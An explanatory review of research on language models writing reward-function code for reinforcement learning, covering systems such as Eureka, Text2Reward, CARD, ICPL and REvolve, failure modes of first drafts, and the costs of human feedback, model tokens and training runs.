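# Reward functions written by language models: reducing human feedback, model queries and repeated training

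## Reward functions and what a language model is asked to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. People have usually written it by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also had large language models write it, as ordinary program code, from a sentence describing the task.

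A language model can easily write a reward function, but testing it usually means training an agent with it, which can take hours. The first draft is often poor, and fixing it takes human feedback, more queries to the model, or more training. Most research in this area aims to reduce one of these.

### One task: opening a drawer

Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, includes one in which a robot arm is instructed to open a drawer by its handle. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which consists of the gripper's position, the distance between its fingers, and the handle's position and orientation. It then chooses an *action*, here a small change in the gripper's position plus a force for the fingers. The simulator computes the next state and the cycle repeats. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early system for generating reward code, each attempt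 at a Meta-World task ran for 500 steps.

The agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, nowadays almost always a neural network. One attempt leaves behind a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Xie and colleagues used 0.99 on Meta-World and, for one of their two training algorithms, 0.85 on a second benchmark. A reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 4% when it is 0.85.

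Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Most work in this field uses one of two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gathers fresh experience with the current policy, updates the policy from it and then discards it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the first approach as usually more stable and the second as more data-efficient. With either algorithm, a *training run* is one complete round of training that turns a reward function into a policy.

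### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 if it is open and 0 otherwise. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real robot that learns from this kind of reward. A camera monitors a stack of plastic drawers, and the robot receives its reward only when the second drawer, marked with a strip of red tape, is fully open.

Such a *sparse* reward specifies exactly what the designer wants, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If it never opens the drawer within the 100 steps of an episode, every trajectory scores zero, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from an attempt that came nowhere close. The team that used the red tape collected ten demonstrations by remote control to help the robot learn.

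A *dense* reward also scores progress at every step. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives one for a simulated drawer with two terms, a bonus for bringing the gripper near the handle and a larger one for the fraction by which the drawer is open. Adding a small penalty on large movements, a common habit, makes a complete reward program:

```python
def reward(gripper_pos, handle_pos, open_fraction, action):
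    reach   = 1 - np.tanh(5 * np.linalg.norm(gripper_pos - handle_pos))
    opening = 2 * open_fraction
    effort  = -0.01 * np.linalg.norm(action)
    total   = reach + opening + effort
    return total, {"reach": reach, "opening": opening, "effort": effort}
```

With the gripper 20 centimetres from the handle, `reach` is about 0.24. At 5 centimetres it is about 0.76, and at the handle it is 1. From there, only pulling raises the total, which is close to 3 when the drawer is fully open. The three named terms are *reward components*. Because the program returns them separately, anyone can plot each one during training and see, for instance, that `reach` rose while `opening` stayed at zero. Real reward functions have a similar structure. The drawer-opening reward in *MIRROR* (2026) has four components, for reaching, opening, the alignment of gripper and handle, and the size of the action.

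Dense rewards carry their own risk, because the agent maximises the total reward over time and not the reward at any single moment. Suppose the reward program stayed the same but the episode ended as soon as the drawer was fully open. A policy that held the drawer at 95% would then collect about 2.9 at every step until time ran out, while a policy that opened it fully would collect nothing further.

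### The request to the model

For a task in a different simulator, Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 in two short sentences that a mobile robot must open a cabinet drawer and that the task is over when the drawer's position exceeds a target value. They also sent a description of the simulator's variables as Python classes and a short list of what such rewards typically contain, such as the distance from gripper to object, the gap between current and desired state, and a penalty on actions. The model had to return one function that computes a number. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system that trains a policy for every program the model proposes, instead supplies the simulator's own source code and asks for the reward's components separately, as in the example above.

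GPT-4's program for the cabinet drawer has a distance term with weight 0.4, a goal term with weight 0.4 and an action penalty with weight 0.2. It also adds a bonus of 1 whenever the drawer is still, so a robot that does nothing collects the bonus at every step. The expert-written reward for the same task gives its bonus for stillness only after the drawer has passed the target.

Anyone who can read Python can spot this mistake, but it is harder to tell whether it does any harm. The robot loses the bonus only while the drawer is moving. It gets the bonus back once the open drawer comes to rest, and by then it also scores better on the goal term, so the policy with the highest return may well open the drawer. But to find that policy, a learning algorithm has to get past the period when pulling lowers the reward, and the code doesn't show whether it will.

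### The reward design problem

Researchers have a compact way of stating the difficulty, which Ma and colleagues adapt from a definition that Singh and colleagues published in 2010. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. Let $F$ be the *task metric*, the independent measure of success, such as the share of attempts in which the drawer ends up open. The problem is to find

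$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\;F(A(R)).$$

When a language model does the writing, $R$ ranges over programs, and a sentence in English says what the task is.

A reward program's score is the success rate of the policy that $A$ trains with it, so measuring the score requires running $A$. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Scripted Search* that $F(A(R))$ has no formula to analyse, and that the usual shortcuts for such problems fit badly. Adjusting the constants in a program leaves its structure unchanged, and fitting a statistical model of the score would itself require many training runs. Because training involves chance, a single run gives only an estimate of the score. Ma and colleagues train five policies for each final reward function and average the results.

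On machines with a single graphics processor, Xie and colleagues needed about half an hour to train each policy on Meta-World and between half an hour and ten hours on the harder benchmark, so a search that tries 100 programs would take 50 to 1,000 hours of computing. Li and colleagues also estimate that a full search takes hundreds of hours. Xie and colleagues had earlier suggested that examining the code before training might save some of this time.

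Any such examination has to account for $A$, the learning algorithm in the formula. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how much the value of a reward function depends on the algorithm that learns from it. They used a small grid with food and water in different corners, where an agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by how often the agents ate.

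Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the reward functions again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a smaller comparison of 107 reward functions across four algorithms, the highest correlation for any pair of algorithms was 0.25, between PPO and a closely related algorithm, and most were near zero. These results come from one grid world, so they are weak evidence about robot arms. Still, they show that a reward function can be good only with a particular algorithm at particular settings. A check that only reads the reward code, or only applies it to old recordings, doesn't account for the algorithm, so it can predict the outcome of training but not exactly.

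### Why hand design is laborious

Human experts write the same kind of formula, but they try fewer candidates and work more patiently. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reproduces a hand-written reward for a drawer-opening arm. The reward adds up six terms, each with its own scale, for distance, rotation, fingers around the handle, drawer opening, finger position and effort. It then adds three bonuses that switch on when the drawer passes positions of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.39, and a correction for what is labelled "bad style" in a code comment. Someone had to choose each of these numbers, presumably by training the arm, watching the results and adjusting.

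Most people refine reward functions by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had each designed a reward function within the previous year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined it this way. Eighteen had judged it by watching the agent after training, and only two by scoring example trajectories. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2021) found trial-and-error design throughout published research on self-driving cars.

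Ma and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 89% of respondents considered their rewards suboptimal, but the published counts do not support this. The closest question was whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training. Four of the 24 answered no, so at most 20 (83%) could have answered yes. Respondents could tick several answers, and 31 of the 35 ticks (89%) were for some version of yes, so the figure may come from counting ticks instead of people.

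Trial and error is also unreliable. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour with the hungry-and-thirsty grid. Participants tried about four reward functions each, and 53% submitted one that failed to express the task in at least some layouts. Most ranked the four situations by how desirable each seemed and assigned rewards to match, without considering what an agent would do to maximize its total reward over 200 steps. One participant thought being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good, so gave it a positive reward. An agent maximizing that reward would stand at the water and drink forever, which is the same problem as the drawer held at 95%.

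One can avoid writing a reward function by learning it from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers the reward from demonstrations of the task. Somebody must be able to give good demonstrations, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour and that the resulting agent struggles to outdo its teacher. The alternative is to show people pairs of trajectories and ask which is better. A neural network then learns a reward $R$ such that the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

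$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. Comparing is much easier than demonstrating, but it takes many answers, and somebody has to give them. Xie and colleagues object further that the learned network is opaque and does not carry over to tasks outside its training data, so a new task means new labels.

### Reward code and other ways of using a model

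A language model could also supply rewards without writing code. One could ask it to score the situation at every step, or train a network to give such scores. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward code from these methods because the model compiles a description into an executable function once, and the function computes the scores from then on.

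The drawer program above needs only a few dozen arithmetic operations per step, far fewer than a trained reward model. *DenseReward* (2026) presents such a model, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that uses the instruction and a short series of camera images to score the current frame between 0 and 1. A model of that size performs roughly eight billion operations for every token it processes, and a training run can easily have a million steps. If each score took a twentieth of a second, a million of them in sequence would take about 14 hours. A general-purpose model accessed through an interface would probably be slower, and its provider would charge for each call. The trained model also first required ten passes over its training data on eight high-end graphics processors, though many tasks can share the resulting model.

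Reward code is also easier to read, as the bonus for the motionless drawer showed. *DenseReward* outputs a word such as "collision" or "fall" when the score drops, which helps with diagnosis, but the rule that produces the score is in the network's weights, where people can't read it. However, a visual model works from pictures, while reward code needs variables like `open_fraction`, which a simulator provides and a physical kitchen does not. This is the main reason nearly all the experiments with reward code take place in simulation.

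### The benchmarks

A handful of simulated benchmarks recur in these experiments:

- Meta-World has a fixed robot arm perform short tabletop tasks such as opening drawers, closing windows and pressing buttons.
- ManiSkill, mostly in its second version, ManiSkill2, covers object handling with more realistic physics, including mobile robots that open cabinets and push chairs.
- Isaac Gym is NVIDIA's simulator for training on graphics processors, which can speed up learning as much as a thousandfold. It comes with tasks for robots ranging from four-legged walkers to quadcopters.
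- Bi-DexHands runs on Isaac Gym and consists of 20 tasks for a pair of five-fingered hands, such as passing an object from one to the other.
- HumanoidBench gives a simulated humanoid robot whole-body tasks, both walking and handling objects.

Researchers usually compare generated rewards with the expert-written ones that come with the benchmarks. Xie and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both used training settings tuned to make the expert rewards work well, and kept those settings for the generated rewards. If the usefulness of a reward function depends on the algorithm as heavily as it did on the grid, this favors the expert rewards, and a generated reward that only matches an expert one may be better than the comparison suggests.

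## Why the first draft often fails, and what each repair costs

A first draft can fail because the program crashes, because it runs but rewards the wrong things, because the instruction didn't fully specify the wanted behaviour, or because the reward doesn't suit the training algorithm. Better coding models mostly help with the crashes. The other failures usually show up only after a training run, so they take more time and compute to find and fix.

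### Code that does not run

Xie and colleagues read 200 reward programs that GPT-4 wrote for ManiSkill2 tasks. They found errors in 13 of the 100 programs written without a worked example in the prompt, and in 10 of the 100 written with one. Of the 13 errors made without an example, only three were in syntax or array shapes. The other ten were mistakes about the simulator's code: six programs used a property that belongs to a different class of object, three used a property that does not exist, and one imported the wrong package.

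Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, found much higher error rates. Their system, CARD, checks revised reward code against stored trajectories before spending a training run on it. They compared it with Text2Reward, Eureka and L2R (Language to Rewards), an earlier system in which people write the reward terms and the model only selects terms and sets their coefficients. With a GPT-4 version from November 2023, these shares of the generated programs failed to execute:

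| System | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| Eureka | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| CARD | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| L2R | 2% | 11% | 6% |

L2R does best because people have already written most of its code. CARD beats Eureka overall, but only because of its results on Meta-World. On ManiSkill2, Eureka beats CARD.

CARD's error rates also seem to come from very few programs. They are zero on eight tasks and 25%, 25%, 40% and 57% on the other four. A single search per task that requested programs until three worked would produce these rates, as 1/4, 1/4, 2/5 and 4/7. If so, CARD's average comes from 44 programs across all twelve tasks, while Eureka's search generates 96 for each task, and the gap between 12% and 17% is too small to be meaningful.

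Sun and colleagues found that Text2Reward fails 47% of the time on ManiSkill2, whereas Text2Reward reported 13%. They used a newer version of GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the original one. The errors they describe also include programs that ignored the required template, a category missing from the earlier count. Either difference could explain the gap.

Crashes are quick to detect because the function only has to run once. Xie and colleagues sent the error message back to GPT-4, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. CARD instead discards the program and asks again, up to ten times, because a model repairing an error may also change the program's logic. At an error rate of 48%, this takes about two queries per working program. Eureka requests 16 programs at once and needs only one that runs. At least one nearly always does, but on the worst task in the comparison, unlocking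 a door, 88% of Text2Reward's programs failed. At that rate, all 16 would fail about one time in eight.

### Code that runs but trains badly

In one ManiSkill2 task, a robot arm must lift a cube by 20 centimetres. CARD's first draft of the reward function gave 0.5 points at every step while the gripper held the cube and another 1 once the cube reached the target height, with small penalties for distance and large movements. After 192,000 training steps, the policy had a success rate of zero. It averaged 77 points for gripping and none for lifting per 200-step episode, so it held the cube for about 155 steps without lifting it to the target height.

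The draft gives no credit for raising the cube part of the way, so the policy has to reach the full height by chance. Finishing may even have earned less reward than stopping short, as with the drawer held at 95%. Sun and colleagues print a successful episode that ended after 104 steps, while the failed ones ran for all 200. If training episodes also ended on success, lifting the cube would earn 1.5 once, and holding it on the table would earn 0.5 at every remaining step. With the team's discount factor of 0.85, holding it would be worth about 3.3 before penalties, more than twice as much as lifting it.

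A reward can also fail because of its scale alone. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a Eureka-style search to train a robot hand to rotate objects between its fingers. Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success to whatever reward the language model writes. Generated rewards differ widely in size, so the same bonus can outweigh everything else in one reward and have almost no effect in another. *Text2Touch* instead gave the model the bonus, and a penalty for ending the episode early, as variables it could scale. The study tested five language models, with 100 reward functions for each combination of model and prompt. With the fixed bonus, the solve rate was zero for every model. With the adjustable bonus and a full list of the simulator's variables, solve rates ranged from 10% to 84%.

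The same experiment shows that whether a program runs is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote runnable code 92% and 93% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. But their solve rates (the share of episodes in which the hand reached more than one rotation target) were 28% and 16%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o.

A poor first draft can be worse than none. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for small grid puzzles that otherwise reward only reaching the goal. In a puzzle about crossing a gap in a lava field, agents succeeded 64% of the time with the goal reward alone and 38% with the model's first draft added. The spread between runs was around 20 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. One common fault was reward flooding, their term for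 an agent collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The other was that the model misunderstood the simulator's interface or the meaning of its variables.

Whether a draft works depends a good deal on luck. On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across drafts, but 0.3 points across training runs that used the same draft. In such a case, writing a new draft is far more useful than training again with the old one. In their robot-control tasks, chance in training mattered more and rewriting the reward helped less.

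### Instructions that leave the behaviour open

Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. The instruction did not specify which way up the robot should be, and the first trained policy made it lie in the orientation the user did not want. In another of their examples, a robot told to open a cabinet can pull the handle or pry at the edge of the door, and prying is more likely to damage the cabinet and the robot.

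When a user leaves a preference unstated, the reward code may have no bugs and still produce behavior the user dislikes. The task metric may also miss the problem, because a door that the robot has pried open still counts as open. A better model can predict more accurately what most people would want, or it can request clarification, but it has no access to a preference that nobody has stated.

### Rewards that depend on the training method

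L2R was designed for model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates short sequences of actions and carries out the start of the best one. When Xie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, it worked on only two of six ManiSkill2 tasks, partly because L2R treats an object as a single point and so describes objects such as office chairs poorly.

To remove that handicap, they deleted every `if` and `else` from the experts' rewards but kept the detailed object surfaces, so that each reward became a plain sum of terms, as in L2R. Agents trained on these rewards did about as well as those trained on GPT-4's first drafts on the three easier tasks, but failed on the three harder ones. Reinforcement learning evidently needed rewards that change between stages of the task. It is less clear whether a planner would have succeeded with the plain sums, because the experiment did not test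 the same rewards under both methods.

Training settings can also matter, as they did on the hungry-and-thirsty grid. Ma and colleagues noticed that agents improved less smoothly when trained on Eureka's rewards than on human-written ones. They suspected the cause was the PPO settings, which favoured the human-written rewards.

### What stronger models fix

The closest recent measurements of crashes come from other kinds of code. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested 240 input scripts for LAMMPS, a molecular simulator with its own scripting language. Of the scripts written by models released before 2026, 74% passed a syntax check but only 32% ran without error on the first attempt. Later models improved mostly on two of the three prompts, and the third remained difficult for all models. A good coding model can therefore still fail on an unfamiliar simulator.

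*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave language models access to a compiler, and the share of programs that compiled rose from 18% to 97% for one small model, but the number of correct solutions did not change significantly. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) examined 446 generated software projects and found that only 17% of the failures were projects that could not be built, imported or loaded for testing.

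Crashes are nearly a solved problem when a system can run the code and try again, but bad scaling and shaping are only partly solved. Wang and colleagues compared Haiku 4.5, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro using a first prompt that fully described the interface and warned against the usual mistakes. Later rounds of revision brought no statistically reliable gain for any of the models on either of two puzzles. With ten training seeds per comparison, the study could have missed a real gain, but many bad drafts seem to come from prompts with too little detail.

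Results look worse in harder domains. *medR* (2026) evaluated rewards for policies that learn medical treatment from recorded data, and found that reward code written directly by several models, including GPT-5, was consistently suboptimal. GPT-5's reward for treating sepsis scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence. *medR* attributes the lower score to inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. *medR* proposes a competing method, so the comparison may be somewhat biased.

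Even as language models get better at coding, some of their first drafts will probably still fail because the instructions were unclear or because the reward doesn't suit the learning algorithm. The person who wrote the instructions has to clarify them, and it usually takes a training run to find out whether a reward suits the algorithm.

### Three separate costs

Repairs use up human attention, model tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge) and training runs. The total cost of arriving at a reward function is

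$$C = w_H H + w_T T + w_N N,$$

where $H$ is the hours people spend, $T$ the number of tokens and $N$ the number of training runs. The weights are prices: $w_H$ for an hour of someone's time, $w_T$ for a token, and $w_N$ for a training run, which is its length multiplied by the hourly cost of the computer.

A method can use fewer tokens while requiring more human work. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, L2R used about 2,300 tokens per task, but people first had to write its reward terms. Text2Reward used about 1,700 without feedback, but its improved versions need a person to watch the trained agent and comment.

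### Tokens and GPU hours for one search

Sun and colleagues counted an average of 662,883 tokens per search for Eureka and 14,182 for CARD across the 12 tasks, so Eureka used about 47 times as many. In their comparison, each Eureka search made 96 queries (16 at the start and 16 in each of five rounds of revision), while each CARD search made three. Ma and colleagues' original Eureka procedure used 80 queries per search and five searches per task.

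The same team timed training on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The table shows those times multiplied by 96 and by 3, assuming that every program runs and that the search trains one policy per program, with one random seed each.

| Task | Hours per run | 96 candidates | 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Meta-World task, Lift Cube | 0.5 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Turn Faucet | 0.9 | 86 | 2.7 |
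| Open Cabinet Door | 1.3 | 125 | 3.9 |
| Pick Cube | 1.4 | 134 | 4.2 |
| Open Cabinet Drawer | 2.1 | 202 | 6.3 |
| Push Chair | 4.1 | 394 | 12.3 |

Across all 12 tasks, this comes to about 1,277 GPU hours (53 days on one card) with 96 candidates and 40 hours with three. Both figures are somewhat high, because at an error rate of 17% Eureka would train only about 80 of its 96 programs, and CARD skips training when a revised program fails its check. But the table leaves out the final evaluation. Training five policies with the chosen reward, as these studies do, takes 2.5 hours on a Meta-World task, which is longer than the whole three-candidate search.

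Token prices vary widely between models, but this estimate assumes $10 per million tokens and 50 cents per hour on the graphics card. At those prices, Eureka's average search costs $6.63 in tokens and about $53 in training. CARD's costs 14 cents in tokens and $1.66 in training, and the $1.80 total would pay for about two minutes of a person's time at $50 an hour. Tokens would have to cost $80 per million for Eureka to spend as much on them as on training.

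This can change when the model works as an agent. Li and colleagues let their agent look through the records of all earlier attempts before writing new candidates. It used about 199,000 tokens per candidate, compared with 7,400 for Eureka in the same test. At that rate, a search of 128 candidates takes about 25 million tokens, or $254 at the price above. Training took about an hour per candidate on an RTX 4090, or $64 in total at the same hourly rate. Li and colleagues describe training as the dominant cost. It surely accounts for most of the waiting time, but it costs more money than the tokens only if they are priced below about $2.50 per million. The price could be that low, because 89% of these tokens are input, which providers usually price lower than output.

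A cheaper language model saves money on tokens, but a weak one can waste far more on training. *RF-Agent* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, citing GPT-4's high cost, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) chose the small gpt-4.1-nano as good enough for generating rewards. But when Li and colleagues switched to a model without reasoning ability, most searches used up their whole budget without finding a reward that trained a successful policy or beat the reference.

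### Where each cost dominates

When a simulation needs very little compute, no part of the search takes much time or money. Wang and colleagues' grid puzzles need one to four queries and train on an ordinary processor, so the largest demand is probably on a person's time, to describe the puzzle and check the result. Fast parallel simulators also make larger searches practical. Ma and colleagues finished each Eureka search in less than a day on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, though that could still mean up to 192 GPU hours.

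The slower the simulation, the larger the share of search time spent on training. In Li and colleagues' tests, evaluating one candidate took 9 minutes for a single traffic junction and 134 minutes for a pair of robot hands pouring from a kettle. At those rates, 128 candidates would take 19 hours for the junction and 286 hours for the hands. The rotating hand in *Text2Touch* needs 8 billion simulation steps for full training, so Field and colleagues compared candidates after 150 million steps each. A search over 20 candidates then takes 3 billion steps, less than half of one full run.

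On a real robot, repeated training quickly becomes impractical. The real version of that hand makes 20 movements per second, so 150 million steps would take 87 days and 8 billion would take more than 12 years. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids training altogether by having a model revise the robot's behaviour after every trial. Each attempt needs only one trial and one query, plus the time of anyone who has to reset the scene. By the paper's own account, however, peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

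Human attention is the largest expense when only a person can judge the result, for example whether a humanoid runs with a natural gait. Eureka normally gives the model only statistics as feedback, such as the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward component, as *RDA* (2026) points out in its comparison with GPT-5. These reveal little about how a movement looks. If someone spent two minutes watching each of 96 candidates, a search would take more than three hours of their time, or $160 at the wage above, which is three times the cost of its training. When Ma and colleagues had a person give the feedback, they cut the number of candidates per round from 16 to one.

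## What human feedback supplies, and what it takes to remove it

A person who watches a trained agent can improve its reward function in several ways. They can correct a failure, for instance by pointing out that the gripper never closes on the cube. They can clarify an ambiguous instruction, as when the four-legged robot lay down the wrong way up. They can choose between successful behaviours, such as two ways of running that cover the same distance.

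A *success signal*, an automatic check of whether an attempt achieved the task, replaces part of the work of correcting failures. It detects that a policy failed, but not why. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka only the task metric, without its usual statistics on each reward component, the average score fell by 28.6%.

A success signal resolves an ambiguous instruction only if whoever wrote the signal had already chosen an interpretation, for instance by checking which way up the robot is lying as well as how low it is.

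A success signal doesn't distinguish between successful behaviours. If $F(\pi_1)=F(\pi_2)$ and a person prefers $\pi_1$, a search that uses only $F$ has no basis for selecting $\pi_1$ over $\pi_2$. A graded metric such as speed would break the tie, but possibly in favour of the policy the person likes less.

### Text2Reward: a comment after each training run

Text2Reward collects human feedback as written comments. One round goes as follows:

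1. GPT-4 writes a reward program from the instruction and the description of the simulator. In some runs it also sees one expert-written reward for a similar task.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy with that reward.
3. The user watches videos of the policy and sees its learning curve, but not the code.
4. The user describes what the robot did and what should improve.
5. GPT-4 receives its old code together with these remarks, reconsiders which steps are missing or wrong, and writes a new program for the next training run.

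Many tasks don't need the last three steps. Xie and colleagues tested 17 manipulation tasks, and on 13 of them, rewards generated without feedback did about as well as expert-written ones, or better.

In the Stack Cube task, a robot arm must place one cube on another, let go and leave it still. None of GPT-4's first-draft reward functions solved this reliably. When GPT-4 had seen an expert's reward function for another task, two rounds of human comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. When it had not, the first drafts were worse and the comments helped less. The better result therefore depended on both the expert's code and the comments.

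The experiment used only three samples per condition. It also didn't test GPT-4 rewriting the code without feedback, so part of the gain may have come simply from getting another draft. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, without looking at the code, but they knew the simulator and what a good reward for stacking looks like. Xie and colleagues say the method suits users with no programming experience, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

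When the robot lay down the wrong way, one sentence of feedback about which way its torso should face led to a policy that made it lie as the user wanted. The same paper reports a 98% success rate for lying down with a first-draft reward, which the researchers judged from videos of 100 attempts. If that was the policy the user rejected, the researchers were counting attempts as successes even though the robot lay in a way the user didn't want.

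### Eureka: comments on a running gait

Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated humanoid learning to run, replacing Eureka's automatic statistics with a person's written comments. They then showed 20 people who were new to the project two videos in random order, one of the resulting policy and one of the policy from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, which ran more steadily but a bit slower, so it would have ranked lower on a speed metric.

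Twenty viewers are enough to show that people broadly agree about these two videos. But the test compares only two policies, so it can't show how often comments lead to a better gait.

People can also help by supplying the first reward function. On a selection of two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the benchmark's human-written reward instead of having it write the first one itself. The resulting rewards beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task, even where the human reward was poor. They suspect that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a formula.

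### ICPL: picking the best and worst video

Some preferences are hard to put into words, so In-Context Preference Learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) asks people only to choose between videos of trained policies. A language model writes six working reward programs, and the system trains a policy with each. A person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the programs behind those two videos, the values of their components during training, and a record of earlier winners, and writes six more programs. After five rounds, the person picks the overall best from the five winners.

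To compare this with methods that ask about pairs, the researchers convert it into pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. The final choice among five winners takes another four:

$$5\times(5+4)+4=49.$$

In most of the experiments, a program replaces the human and picks the videos with the highest and lowest task metric. The language model is not given the metric. The conventional alternatives train a neural network on preferences, using up to 15,000 simulated comparisons in these experiments. The table gives scores on the five tasks that the researchers later repeated with volunteers. Higher is better, and each score is the best of five runs.

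| Task | Best conventional method, 15,000 comparisons | 30 drafts, no feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged robot | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold. The table supports a large saving, but most of it doesn't come from learning preferences. In every row, thirty drafts written without feedback beat conventional methods given 15,000 comparisons, because the language model can read the task description and the simulator's code, while the conventional methods start with no knowledge of the task. Simulated choices then add 29% on the four-legged robot and 40% on the Shadow Hand.

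Real choices by volunteers add less, 19% and 13% on the same two tasks. The gain is about 1% on the humanoid and the Allegro Hand, and the researchers count an improvement on only three of the five tasks. Some of the gain may come from a newer model rather than the feedback, because the volunteers worked with GPT-4o, while the figures for drafts without feedback match those from the earlier experiments with an older GPT-4.

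The volunteers had trouble judging some videos. One volunteer, choosing the fastest humanoid, picked a policy that scored 4.5 over one that scored 5.9 because the two ran in different directions. The chosen policies still improved in later rounds, reaching almost 7 by the fifth. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands because nobody could tell from the video whether the robot was obeying.

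The clearest case for human choice is making a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no metric. The most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so it would pass a simple height check. A volunteer chose a robot that never left the ground but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and leaning forward before it jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one found without feedback, though they compared only one pair of videos, as in the Eureka test.

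Choosing takes a few minutes per round, but people have to wait several hours for each round of training. An experiment with a volunteer lasted two to three days.

### REvolve: votes as evolutionary fitness

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses many more judgments. It runs an evolutionary search over a population of reward programs, in which GPT-4 creates new programs by changing one component of an existing program or combining components from two. Human judgments determine each program's *fitness*, the score that decides which programs survive and reproduce. Evaluators watch pairs of videos, choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what looked good or needs work. GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it revises a program.

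The Elo system, familiar from chess, converts the votes into scores. Every program starts at 1,500. When programs $A$ and $B$ have scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ and its new score are

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}},\qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A+32\,(f-E_A),$$

where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A program that beats an equal gains 16 points. If it beats one rated 100 points higher, it gains about 20. A new program joins one of the subgroups of the population if its score is at least that subgroup's average.

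Each search runs for seven generations of 16 programs. In every generation, ten evaluators each judge 20 pairs of videos. That makes 1,400 judgments, almost 29 times ICPL's 49. Each video lasts 30 to 40 seconds, so watching the two videos in each pair one after the other takes 23 to 31 hours in total. At $50 an hour, this costs roughly $1,200 to $1,600.

Hazra and colleagues compared this with an automatic version, in which a hand-written formula supplies the fitness and training statistics replace the comments. They also ran Eureka both ways. New evaluators then rated the best policy from each method:

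| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

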